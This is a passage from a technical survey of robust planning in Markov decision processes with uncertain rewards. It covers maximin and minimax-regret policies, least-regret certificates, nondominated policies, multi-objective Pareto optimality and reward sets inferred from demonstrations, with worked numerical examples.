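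McMahan and colleagues found that solving the linear program directly was slow for large maps. Their faster method keeps a short list of policies and a short list of cost vectors, solves the small game between them, and then adds each side's best reply to the other's current mixture. Finding the robot's best reply is an ordinary planning problem with known costs. The two replies also bound the value of the full game from below and above, so the method can stop when the bounds are close. On a 54 by 45 grid with 32 cost vectors, it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 56.8 seconds for the direct program. On a 135 by 113 grid with 92 cost vectors, it took 18.3 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for the direct program, though a shortage of memory accounted for part of the 8,713 seconds.

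### From return to regret

Regan and Boutilier object that maximin is too conservative, because it optimises against the worst possible reward and ignores what the policy loses under the others. In the example, raising the upper end of θ's range from 5 to 500 doesn't change the maximin choice, which is to stay in state 1 and collect 1, even though moving might earn 250.

They prefer to compare a policy with the best policy for the same reward. The worst-case regret of d is

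max over r in R and d′ in Φ of r·d′ − r·d,

and the minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy achieves. The statistician Leonard Savage had described this criterion in 1954, without endorsing it. A policy with worst-case regret δ comes with the guarantee that no other policy outperforms it by more than δ, whichever reward in R is the true one.

A policy that mixes A and B in proportions p and 1−p has return p + (1−p)θ/2. Its regret is 1−p at θ = 0, where A is better, and 1.5p at θ = 5, where B is better. Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.4.

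| Policy | Return at θ = 0 | Return at θ = 5 | Regret at θ = 0 | Regret at θ = 5 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B: move once, then stay | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4A + 0.6B | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The compromise has the occupancy measure (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0). By the division formula, a stationary policy achieves it by staying in state 1 with probability 4/7 on each visit.

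Maximin also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. Subtracting θ/2 from all four entries of the candidate (1, 0, θ, 0) leaves all regrets unchanged. But the returns become 1 − θ/2 for A, 0 for B and −θ/2 for C, so maximin chooses B instead of A. This is a serious weakness when the candidates come from observed behaviour, which can't determine such constants.

Minimax regret also has a weakness: the candidate rewards with the largest numbers dominate, so comparing regrets across candidates again requires a normalisation. If θ can be as high as 500, the minimax-regret mixture puts a weight of only 0.004 on A, and its guaranteed return falls to 0.004. Someone who needs a return of at least 1 should still prefer maximin.

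### Why worst-case regret is hard to compute

For a fixed policy with occupancy measure d and a fixed rival d′, the difference r·d′ − r·d is linear in r. The regret is the maximum of these linear functions over all rivals, so it is convex in r. The worst reward maximises the regret, and a search for it can stop at a local maximum that is not global. Minimising the regret over a polytope of rewards would be easy, because any local minimum of a convex function is also global.

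The equal mixture of A and B has a regret of 0.5 at θ = 0, zero at θ = 2 and 0.75 at θ = 5. A search that starts at θ = 1 and moves toward higher regret stops at θ = 0 and misses the larger regret at θ = 5. Alternating between the best rival policy and the worst reward also fails, because at θ = 1 the best rival is A, the worst reward against A is θ = 0, and the best rival there is A again. The problem is difficult because it involves the product r·d′, in which both the reward r and the rival's occupancy measure d′ are unknown.

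The largest value of a convex function over a polytope does occur at a vertex. If R has few vertices r₁, …, rₖ, minimax regret is therefore no harder than maximin. One solves an ordinary MDP for each vertex to find its highest return oᵢ, and then solves

minimise δ subject to oᵢ − rᵢ·d ≤ δ for every i, Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

A minimax regret policy can be hard to compute when R has a short description but a huge number of vertices. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing one is NP-hard when the rewards are unknown. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite the result for the case where R is a bounded polytope given by linear inequalities. The result concerns the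 hardest cases, and Xu and Mannor also propose algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. One is a linear program over the policies that are optimal under some candidate reward, which works well if there are few such policies.

A small construction shows how a polytope of rewards can hide a hard combinatorial problem. Take n states that the process never leaves, each with probability 1/n of being the starting state. State i has two actions, with rewards zᵢ and −zᵢ. The policy that tosses a fair coin everywhere has a return of zero, while the best policy earns |zᵢ| in state i, so the regret of the coin-tosser is the average of the |zᵢ|. Now let R contain all z with entries between −1 and 1 that satisfy

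a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ = 0

for given positive integers aᵢ. The worst-case regret is 1 exactly when every zᵢ can be 1 or −1, which means that the integers split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-complete problem. For the integers 3, 1, 1 and 1 it does, with 3 on one side, so the worst-case regret is 1. For 3, 1 and 1 it doesn't, and the worst-case regret is 8/9.

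The coin-tossing policy also has the smallest worst-case regret in this construction. If z is in R then so is −z, and any policy's regrets at z and −z average to the mean of the |zᵢ|, so at least one of them is that large or larger. The minimax policy is therefore easy to find here, even though its worst-case regret is hard to compute.

### Building the worst case one constraint at a time

Regan and Boutilier turn minimax regret into a linear program with a constraint for every pair of a reward r and a rival d′:

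minimise δ subject to r·d′ − r·d ≤ δ for all r in R and d′ in Φ, Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

There are infinitely many constraints, but usually only a few matter. Their algorithm therefore keeps a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward and a rival. The master program minimises δ subject only to the constraints for the listed pairs, so its value is a lower bound on the minimax regret. The adversary's program then computes the true worst-case regret of the master's policy, which is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the policy is optimal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the adversary's reward and rival to the list and repeats.

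The θ example needs two rounds if the list starts with θ = 5 and its best policy B:

| Round | Pairs on the list | Master's policy | Lower limit | Upper limit | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (θ = 5, B) | B | 0 | 1 | (θ = 0, A) |
| 2 | (θ = 5, B), (θ = 0, A) | 0.4A + 0.6B | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The final list also gives a short proof that every policy has a maximum regret of at least 0.6. If θ = 0 has weight 0.6 and θ = 5 has weight 0.4, the highest returns average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. A policy's average return equals its return under the average reward, θ = 2, and the value bound v = (2,4) shows that this return is at most 1. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 0.6, and so a regret of at least 0.6 under one of the two rewards.

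#### The adversary's program

The master program is about as easy to solve as an ordinary MDP. Nearly all the difficulty is in the adversary's step, where the reward is multiplied by the rival policy's frequencies. Regan and Boutilier remove this product by describing the rival with state values instead. They can't use the value program as it stands, because it minimises v, while the adversary's objective increases with the optimal return. Maximising v subject to the Bellman inequalities would have no finite answer, since those inequalities bound v only from below.

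So the adversary also chooses an action in each state, using a variable I(s,a) that is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. In outline, the program maximises (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d over r in R, v and I, subject to

v(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + K(1 − I(s,a)) for every pair (s,a).

For the chosen action, the last term vanishes and v(s) can't exceed what that action earns. For the other actions, the constant K is large enough that the inequality has no effect. All the expressions are linear, but the variables I(s,a), one for each state-action pair, must be 0 or 1, which makes this a mixed-integer program. Such programs can take exponential time to solve. The constants should be as small as possible while keeping the inequalities valid, so Regan and Boutilier compute them from the optimal values under the highest and lowest possible rewards.

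They tested the algorithm on random MDPs in which each action can lead to only a few states. With ten states and five actions, the gap between the limits shrank quickly at first, so someone who needs only a rough answer can stop early. The running time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they concluded that the exact method is feasible only for small problems.

#### An approximation that can miss the worst case

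To save time, Regan and Boutilier drop the requirement that I(s,a) be a whole number. This makes the program linear, but v can now include a fraction of K and no longer describes a real policy. They therefore keep only the reward the program returns, solve the ordinary MDP for it, and compute the regret under that reward. The average error was well under 10% and didn't grow with the number of states.

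An approximate adversary finds a reward that belongs to R but may not be the worst one, so the regret under that reward is a lower bound on the worst-case regret. The master problem's value is still a lower bound on the minimax regret, but the algorithm no longer gives an upper bound. The adversary may miss a reward under which the policy does badly.

A guarantee needs value bounds that cover all of R. Writing v as a linear function of the reward plus a constant provides them at moderate cost. In the example, take

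v(1) = 2 + 0.6θ and v(2) = 1 + 1.8θ.

All four Bellman inequalities hold for every θ from 0 to 5, so no policy earns more than v(1)/2 = 1 + 0.3θ. The compromise earns 0.4 + 0.3θ, which is 0.6 less for every θ. In larger problems, such a v must satisfy each inequality for every reward in R, and the dualisation used for maximin turns all these requirements into one linear program. The resulting bound may be loose, because a linear function can't match optimal values that change nonlinearly with the reward.

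### Asking about the reward

When the minimax regret is too large, learning more about the reward can reduce it. Regan and Boutilier start with an interval for each reward and ask questions of the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the interval, so either answer halves the interval. One can also pose the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so that people don't have to name a number.

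In the θ example, the first question is whether θ is at least 2.5. If it is, B is optimal for every remaining θ, so the minimax regret falls to zero even though θ could still be anywhere between 2.5 and 5. If it isn't, the best mixture is 0.8A + 0.2B, with a minimax regret of 0.2, and the next question is whether θ is at least 1.25.

When many rewards are unknown, one must also decide which to ask about. A simple strategy picks the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" strategy multiplies each interval's width by how often the minimax policy or the adversary's competing policy visits its state-action pair, and picks the largest product. It skips rewards that neither policy collects, since asking about them can't lower the regret.

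They compared the two strategies on 20 random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95, where a simulated user answered from a hidden true reward. They ran each strategy with both minimax and maximin policies. With minimax policies and the "current solution" strategy, the regret guarantee reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove that it was.

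By the end, the "current solution" strategy had reduced the total width of the reward intervals only to 67.8% of its original value. Asking about the widest interval had reduced it to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly. The "current solution" strategy asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few of them. Surprisingly, except at the very beginning, it also produced higher guaranteed returns than the maximin methods, which optimise the guaranteed return. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the more informative questions.

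In their second test, Regan and Boutilier divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed, with 90 states and 10 actions. Answering a question can take a lot of computation, because it may require simulating how useful an allocation is to a server. The computed minimax regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs on average. The maximin version of the strategy asked about 68% of the pairs. Because this test used the linear approximation, the computed minimax regret is only a lower bound. Regret under the hidden true reward is better evidence, and it also fell to almost zero, but a real user wouldn't be able to measure it.

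The simulated user never made a mistake. One wrong answer can remove the true reward from R, and the guarantee then no longer covers the true reward. Regan and Boutilier mention noisy answers as future work.

### Memory, randomisation and observed rewards

Both criteria depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure, and every occupancy measure comes from a stationary policy. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that, for any closed and bounded R, some stationary policy achieves the maximin return, and the same argument works for minimax regret. But the policy may have to randomise. His example has one state and two actions, and either the first earns 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Always choosing the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees 1/2.

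The best policy may also depend on where the process starts, which isn't the case when the reward is known. Another of his examples has two states and γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. The rewards depend on an unknown t between 0 and 1. In the first state, the good action earns 1−t. In the second, the safe action earns 0 and the risky one earns 2t−1. A decision maker who is certain to start in the second state should take the safe action. If the two starting states are equally likely, the decision maker should take the risky action half the time in the second state. The risky action earns more when t is large, which is when the first state earns little, so it offsets the low reward there.

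All of this assumes that the decision maker doesn't see the rewards while acting. McMahan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, because their robot can't tell when a sensor is watching it. If it could, the planning problem would have a hidden state and become much harder. In the example with one state and two possible rewards, a decision maker who sees the first reward knows which action is good from then on, which raises the guaranteed normalised return from 1/2 to 3/4 when γ = 1/2.

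Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears if R is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. The equal mixture of the two rewards gives 1/2 for either action, so observing it doesn't help, and no policy gets more than 1/2. In general, a convex R contains a reward under which no policy of any kind exceeds the maximin return.

This argument fails for regret. Under the equal mixture both actions are equally good, so no policy has any regret. An adversary who wants to cause regret must therefore choose one of the extremes, which reveals information. The θ example shows this even though its R is convex. Suppose the decision maker sees each reward. With probability 7/19, they always stay in state 1. Otherwise they move to state 2, stay there once to see θ, and return to state 1 for good if θ is below 1/2. The second plan earns 1/8 at θ = 0, where B earns nothing, and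 the same as B at θ = 5. Combining the two plans this way gives a worst-case regret of about 0.55, compared with 0.6 for the best policy that can't depend on observed rewards.

### Preparing several policies in advance

In some applications, people must prepare their plans before they learn the true model. A rescue team may train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and find out on arrival which routes are open. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) look for a set of k policies that minimises the worst-case regret when the team can pick the best one after learning the model. In the θ example, preparing both A and B brings the regret to zero.

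They allow only deterministic stationary policies, and their candidates form a finite list of MDPs that can differ in transitions as well as rewards. Under these conditions the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into an MDP with its own transitions, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard when only the rewards differ. With randomised policies and k = 1, that case is the linear program with one regret constraint per candidate. Excluding randomisation can also raise the worst-case regret a lot. In the θ example, the best single deterministic policy is B, with a worst-case regret of 1 instead of 0.6.

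Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over divisions of the candidates into k groups and policies for each group, and discards branches that can't beat the best solution so far. With k = 1 and a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, while an earlier mixed-integer program did so on 3. In a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 combinations of costs, KAPS took 9 seconds, while the mixed-integer program still had a gap of 97.8% between its upper and lower bounds after five minutes. Only the costs vary in that problem, so if randomised policies were acceptable, a linear program with about 2,000 unknowns would solve it exactly.

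Going from one policy to two brought the largest reduction in regret on every type of problem tested, and eliminated regret in two of them. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A device has an unknown amount of slip p between 0 and 1, and a setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p−c)². The available settings are the multiples of 1/8. The best single setting is 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4. Preparing three evenly spaced settings lowers this to 1/16, and preparing five lowers it to 1/64. These numbers assume that the user then picks the best of the prepared settings. In practice a selection rule has to find it by trial, which adds some regret.

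In their problems the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are uncertain, which makes it harder to check a given policy. When only the reward is uncertain, regret is convex in the reward, so the worst reward in a polytope is always at a vertex. But when a policy returns to the same uncertain transition many times, its return is a more complicated nonlinear function of the transition probability. In one of their examples, a single transition probability x is unknown, and one policy's advantage over another is x(1−x)/(4−x). This advantage is zero at both ends of the range and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54, so checking only the vertices would miss it.

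## When a policy is suboptimal under every candidate reward

Worst-case regret bounds how much a policy can lose if the least favourable reward in R is the true one. Sometimes one wants to show instead that a policy is suboptimal under every reward in R. For example, an engineer who can't put exact numbers on delay and fuel may still be able to show that a timetable is wasteful under every plausible pair of numbers. One can do this by computing the policy's least regret over R, which is much easier than computing its worst-case regret.

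### The least-regret program

For a fixed reward r, strong duality makes the regret of d equal to the smallest value of (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d over all value bounds v. The least regret is the smallest such number over R. Both steps are minimisations, so they combine into one program:

minimise (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d over r in R and over v, subject to Mᵀv ≥ r.

The occupancy measure d is known, so the objective is linear in r and v. If R is a polytope {r : Gr ≤ h}, this is a linear program with |S||A| + |S| unknowns. Worst-case regret doesn't simplify this way, because it requires maximising over r while still minimising over v. Kim and colleagues use the same inequalities with a fixed allowance ε on the gap. The least regret is the smallest ε for which some reward in R satisfies these inequalities.

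If the program's optimum is positive, the policy is suboptimal by at least that amount under every candidate reward. If the optimum is zero, the program returns a candidate reward under which the policy is optimal and a value bound that proves it.

Suppose the rewards in the two-state example are (t, 0, 2−2t, 1.2), where t can be anything from 0 to 1, and the policy is "always move" (C).

| Policy | Return | At t = 0 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 1 |
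|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always stay | t | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: move once, then stay | 1 − t | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: always move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ½A + ½B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A beats C only when t is above 0.4, and B beats C only when t is below 0.6. For every t, at least one of them beats C, but neither beats C for all t.

The program minimises v(1)/2 − 0.4 subject to 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and the four Bellman inequalities. Staying in state 1 requires v(1) ≥ 2t. Staying in state 2 requires v(2) ≥ 4 − 4t, and the inequality for moving out of state 1 then requires v(1) ≥ 2 − 2t. Adding the two lower bounds on v(1) gives 2v(1) ≥ 2, so v(1) ≥ 1. The choice t = 1/2 and v = (1,2) satisfies every inequality with v(1) = 1, so the least regret of C is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

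### One rival for every reward

The mixture ½A + ½B earns exactly 0.1 more than C at every t. That a single rival achieves the whole margin is no accident. The least regret is

min over r in R of max over d′ in Φ of r·(d′ − d).

Here the rival d′ may change with the reward. The expression r·(d′ − d) is linear in r for a fixed d′, and linear in d′ apart from a constant for a fixed r. If R is convex, closed and bounded, as Φ is, the minimax theorem for such functions allows the two operations to change places:

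min over r of max over d′ of r·(d′ − d) = max over d′ of min over r of r·(d′ − d).

On the right, one must choose the rival before knowing the reward. So if a policy is suboptimal under every reward in a convex, closed and bounded R, a single occupancy measure beats it under all of them, and the best guaranteed margin equals the least regret. Grand-Clément proves the same exchange for the maximin return, and the argument still holds after subtracting r·d, because that term is linear in r. Syed and Schapire's result on the expert's smallest regret is the special case in which R consists of weighted averages of known features.

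For a polytope, linear programming duality also delivers the rival. The dual of the least-regret program is

maximise −h·y subject to Gᵀy + d′ − d = 0, Md′ = (1−γ)μ0, d′ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The multipliers of the Bellman inequalities are the entries of d′, so a solver that reports multipliers returns the rival along with the least regret. Solving the MDP at the reward the program selects doesn't generally give the rival. In the example, that reward is t = 1/2, where A, B and all their mixtures are optimal. An ordinary MDP solver would probably return A or B, and neither beats C for every t. A mixture with weight p on A earns pt + (1−p)(1−t), which is independent of t only when p = 1/2.

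A deterministic policy has the same occupancy measure as the winning mixture, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). It stays once in state 1, then moves, then stays for good. A decision maker who always moves could switch to this policy and gain 0.1 without learning t.

### Checking the proof

A rival d′ and a vector y are enough to establish that d is suboptimal throughout R. The checker confirms that d′ satisfies the Bellman flow constraints, that y has no negative entries and that Gᵀy = d − d′. For every r in R it then follows, by the same steps as for the maximin return, that

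r·d′ − r·d ≥ −h·y.

If −h·y is positive, the proof is complete. It uses only multiplication and addition, and requires no value function or optimal policy for any reward.

When R is the convex hull of a few vertices, the multipliers are unnecessary. The margin is linear in r, so checking it at each vertex is enough. In the example, the margin of ½A + ½B over C is 0.1 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so it is also 0.1 in between.

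The check also needs no multipliers when each reward lies in its own interval. The rival's gain is smallest when rewards are lowest for the state-action pairs it visits more often than the original policy and highest for those it visits less often. Suppose the original rewards (1, 0, 3, 0) are estimates, and that staying in state 1 earns between 0.9 and 1.1, staying in state 2 between 2.8 and 3.2, and each move between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing "always stay" with "move once, then stay" changes the occupancy measure by (−1, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The smallest possible gain is −1.1 − 0.05 + 1.4 = 0.25, so "always stay" has a regret of at least 0.25 under every reward in these ranges.

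A pair (r, v) from the least-regret program gives an upper bound on the least regret. In the example with t, taking t = 1/2 and v = (1,2) proves that the least regret of C is at most 0.1. The mixture proves that it is at least 0.1, so it is exactly 0.1.

### Why R has to be convex

If the last reward is raised from 1.2 to 1.8, C earns 0.6. B earns 1 at t = 0 and A earns 1 at t = 1, so C has a regret of 0.4 at both ends. But for t between 0.4 and 0.6, neither A nor B earns more than 0.6, so C is optimal there and its minimum regret over the whole interval is zero.

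A policy can thus be suboptimal at every vertex of R and still be optimal somewhere in the middle, whereas the worst-case regret is always attained at a vertex. Finding positive regret at every point of a grid doesn't prove that the policy is suboptimal throughout R either, because the regret may fall to zero between grid points. But if no reward changes by more than δ, the regret changes by at most 2δ, so the grid does prove the claim when every point of R is within δ of a grid point and the regret at each grid point exceeds 2δ. With many unknown rewards such a grid is enormous, and the linear program avoids the need for it.

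Suppose instead that t is known to be either 0 or 1. This two-point R isn't convex. C is suboptimal under both candidates, but no single rival beats it under both. Across the two candidates, A earns 0 and 1, and B earns 1 and 0, so each averages 0.5. C averages 0.6, and no mixture of the three policies averages more. Proving that C is suboptimal under both candidates therefore requires two rivals, one for each.

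C is certain to be suboptimal for the true reward, but it is still the best choice for someone who doesn't know which reward that is. If t is equally likely to be 0 or 1, C has the highest expected return. It also has the highest guaranteed return, 0.6, and the smallest worst-case regret, 0.4. A positive least regret over a convex R is a stronger reason to reject a policy, because the rival is then better whatever probabilities one assigns to the candidates.

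When R isn't convex, one can run the program on its convex hull, the set of all mixtures of its members. If the optimal value is positive, the policy is suboptimal under every reward in R. If it is zero, the test is inconclusive, and one has to split R into convex pieces and test each one.

The set of allowed policies must also be convex. If only deterministic stationary policies are allowed, the mixture in the first version of the example isn't available. At each t, at least one of A and B still beats C, but no single allowed policy beats C at every t. C even has the highest worst-case value of the allowed policies, 0.4 compared with 0 for A and B.

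Economists have proved similar results for choices in general. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) considers several people whose utility functions are known only to lie in convex sets that exclude their boundaries. If no lottery over the alternatives is a Pareto improvement on a given lottery for all utilities in those sets, then the given lottery is efficient for some utilities in them. With one person, and deterministic policies as the alternatives, this is the single-rival result. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) develops a common theory for strategies in games, experiments and monetary lotteries, and shows under certain assumptions that every undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

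### Nondominated policies

In work on uncertain rewards, a policy is called nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in R. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this definition. When R is a polytope, the single-rival result justifies the name, because a policy that isn't optimal for any candidate has a positive least regret, so some rival dominates it.

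They studied nondominated policies because of worst-case regret. An adversary maximising regret picks a reward and then an optimal policy for it, so the adversary's policy is always nondominated. Given a complete list of these policies, the hard step of computing minimax regret becomes one small linear program per policy, which finds the reward that gives that policy its largest advantage. On random problems with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time of their earlier mixed-integer method, excluding the time needed to make the list.

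Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for making the list, πWitness, starts with an optimal policy for an arbitrary reward. It takes each policy on the list, changes one action on a single occasion, and searches R for a reward under which the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list. If it finds one, it solves the MDP for that reward and adds the resulting policy. They prove that such a change exists whenever the list is incomplete, so the algorithm doesn't stop before the list is complete.

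The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers in the reward are unknown. In their tests with 64 states, the reward was a sum of one to four terms, with two unknown numbers per term:

| Unknown numbers in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 s |
| 6 | 760 | 20 min |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 h |

The number of states mattered much less. With two terms in the reward, going from 4 states to 64 only raised the average from about 3 policies to 11.

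πWitness itself causes part of the slowdown, because each of its linear programs has a constraint for every policy already on the list. Oh and Kim avoid this with a geometric method. For each nondominated policy, the rewards in R that make it optimal form a polytope, described by Ng and Russell's inequalities, and these polytopes tile R. The algorithm solves the MDP at one reward, finds the inequalities for the polytope containing that reward, and looks for a reward just across each boundary. It solves the MDP there, adds the policy if it is new, and repeats until no unexplored boundary remains.

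In the version of the example where C earns 0.6, B is optimal at t = 0.1. As t increases, the inequality for staying in state 1 holds up to t = 0.5 and the one for moving in state 2 holds up to t = 0.4, so B's tile ends at 0.4. C is then optimal until t = 0.6, where A's tile begins. If C earns 0.4 instead, B's tile ends at 0.5, where A's begins, and C has no tile.

The time this traversal spends on each policy doesn't depend on how many it has already found, so its total time grows only linearly with the number of policies. On 100 random problems with 8 states and 5 actions, it was significantly faster than πWitness, and on larger problems it was up to several orders of magnitude faster. The experiments also confirmed that listing the policies takes most of the time in computing minimax regret.

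There may be as many as |A| to the power |S| tiles, and even a fast traversal can't finish when there are too many. Oh and Kim therefore also tried following random straight lines through R and collecting the policies along the way. Problems with 64 states and four unknown numbers had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The line version reached a minimax regret within 5% of the correct value in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness stopped at the same accuracy. It used about 730 policies where πWitness needed 72, because it can't choose the useful ones first. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies while they question a user about the reward, because the full list is generally too long to be helpful.

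We can check whether a particular policy is nondominated by solving a single linear program, the least-regret program, no matter how many tiles R has, so we don't need the list for this.

### Several objectives

Uncertainty about t is mathematically the same as having two objectives. The reward (t, 0, 2−2t, 1.2) is a weighted average of (1, 0, 0, 1.2) and (0, 0, 2, 1.2), with weights t and 1−t. Under these two rewards, A has returns (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.4, 0.4). The mixture ½A + ½B has returns (0.5, 0.5), both of which are higher than C's.

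A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better on every objective. When the objectives share the same transition probabilities, the achievable return vectors form a polytope, and Grand-Clément shows that every weakly Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted average of the objectives. This is the single-rival result with R equal to the set of all weighted averages of the objectives. A policy is therefore weakly Pareto optimal if its least regret is zero. If its least regret is positive, some rival is better on every objective.

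The word "weakly" is needed because, if a weight can be zero, a policy can be optimal for some average even though another policy matches it on one objective and beats it on the other. Grand-Clément proves that full Pareto optimality corresponds to strictly positive weights. If x is the return vector of a Pareto optimal policy, then x is the only feasible point when we maximise the sum of all objectives subject to doing no worse than x on any of them. It follows that x maximises the average with weights proportional to 1 + λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the multipliers of these constraints.

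The sign of the least regret doesn't depend on the units of the objectives. Measuring one objective in cents instead of euros multiplies it by 100, but each weighted average of the objectives in the new units is a positive multiple of some weighted average in the old ones. The size of the least regret changes with the units, so it is meaningful only relative to a chosen normalisation.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, use the geometry of the achievable returns to find all Pareto optimal policies. They assume that the process can start in every state. Deterministic policies then lie at the vertices of the polytope of returns, and for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at neighbouring vertices on the Pareto front differ in their action at only one state. Their algorithm solves one MDP to find a first vertex.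 It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that vertex's policy at one state, works out which faces around the vertex belong to the front, and moves along them. Oh and Kim's traversal is similar but moves among rewards instead of return vectors. The more common approach of trying many different weights can easily miss parts of the front that are optimal only for a narrow set of weights.

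Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems need the same kind of proofs because their verification software has had bugs. A typical question is whether some policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 and meets an error with probability at most 0.2. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) supply a vector with the answer, which a user can check against linear inequalities. For a "yes", the vector lists how often a suitable policy uses each state-action pair. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) modifies an existing algorithm to also return a proof when the answer is "no", made up of weights on the objectives and state values. In the example, suppose we ask whether any policy earns at least 0.6 on both objectives when C earns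 0.4. The weights ½ and ½, with v = (1,2), prove that no policy averages more than 0.5, so the answer is no.

If the objectives also differ in their transition probabilities, one rival still suffices, because the returns of all policies with memory still form a convex set, but that rival may need memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = 1/2 and two models in which two actions swap their effects. A stationary policy that earns the maximum of 0.5 in the first model earns 0 in the second, while a policy that tries the other action at the second step earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. Maximising even an equally weighted average of the returns in two such models is NP-hard.

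### When R contains a constant reward

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so if R contains a constant reward, the test can't rule out any policy, however badly it does under the other candidates. This can easily happen when each reward value has its own interval. If some number lies in all of the intervals, then R contains the constant reward equal to that number.

Potential shaping can make such a reward hard to recognize. If the last reward in the example is changed to 1.5, C earns 0.5. At t = 0.5 the rewards are then (0.5, 0, 1, 1.5), which look informative, but every policy, including A, B and C, earns 0.5. These rewards equal Mᵀφ for φ = (1,2), so they are a shaped version of zero. Another linear program can check whether R contains a reward of this type by searching for an r in R and a φ with r = Mᵀφ.

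A nearly constant candidate reward also weakens the test. Every policy's return lies between the reward's smallest and largest entries, so its regret is at most the difference between them. If R contains a reward whose entries differ by at most 0.01, no policy has a least regret above 0.01.

Information about how policies compare can exclude these rewards. If the designer is sure that a policy with occupancy measure d₁ beats one with d₂ by at least some positive m, then R gains the linear constraint r·(d₁ − d₂) ≥ m, which no constant or shaped-constant reward satisfies. Suppose that, with the last reward at 1.5, the designer knows that "always stay" earns at least 0.1 more than "always move". Then t is at least 0.6, and "move once, then stay" has a least regret of 0.2. With m = 0, the constraint would still allow t = 0.5, and every policy's least regret would still be zero.

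## Narrowing the reward set with demonstrations, 2021 to 2026

Demonstrations are one source of the candidate reward set R. Ng and Russell picked a single reward from those that fit an expert's behaviour. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) study the whole set of compatible rewards, now called the feasible reward set. This lets someone choose a reward later, once they know what it is for. Their formula for the set is the one derived earlier, r = Mᵀv − ℓ, where the losses ℓ can be nonzero only for actions the expert doesn't take. Like Ng and Russell, they require the expert to be optimal from every state.

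The reward set is easier to describe than to estimate. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, note that none of the existing algorithms for estimating the whole set could handle large state spaces. In small problems the bigger difficulty is the set's size, and much of the work since 2021 has focused on finding information that shrinks it.

### A weaker expert beside an optimal one

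Optimal behaviour doesn't show how much worse the avoided actions are. If a weaker expert takes one of those actions and is known to perform nearly as well, that puts an upper limit on how much worse the action can be. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents, and has some idea of how far each group is from the best.

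Let dₖ be the occupancy measure of a weaker expert whose regret is at most ξ. Regret is the sum of one-step losses weighted by visits, so

Σ dₖ(s,a) ℓ(s,a) ≤ ξ.

This inequality is linear in the unknown losses ℓ, and it caps each ℓ(s,a) at ξ/dₖ(s,a). Poiani and colleagues require the limit on regret to hold from every starting state, which gives one such inequality per state.

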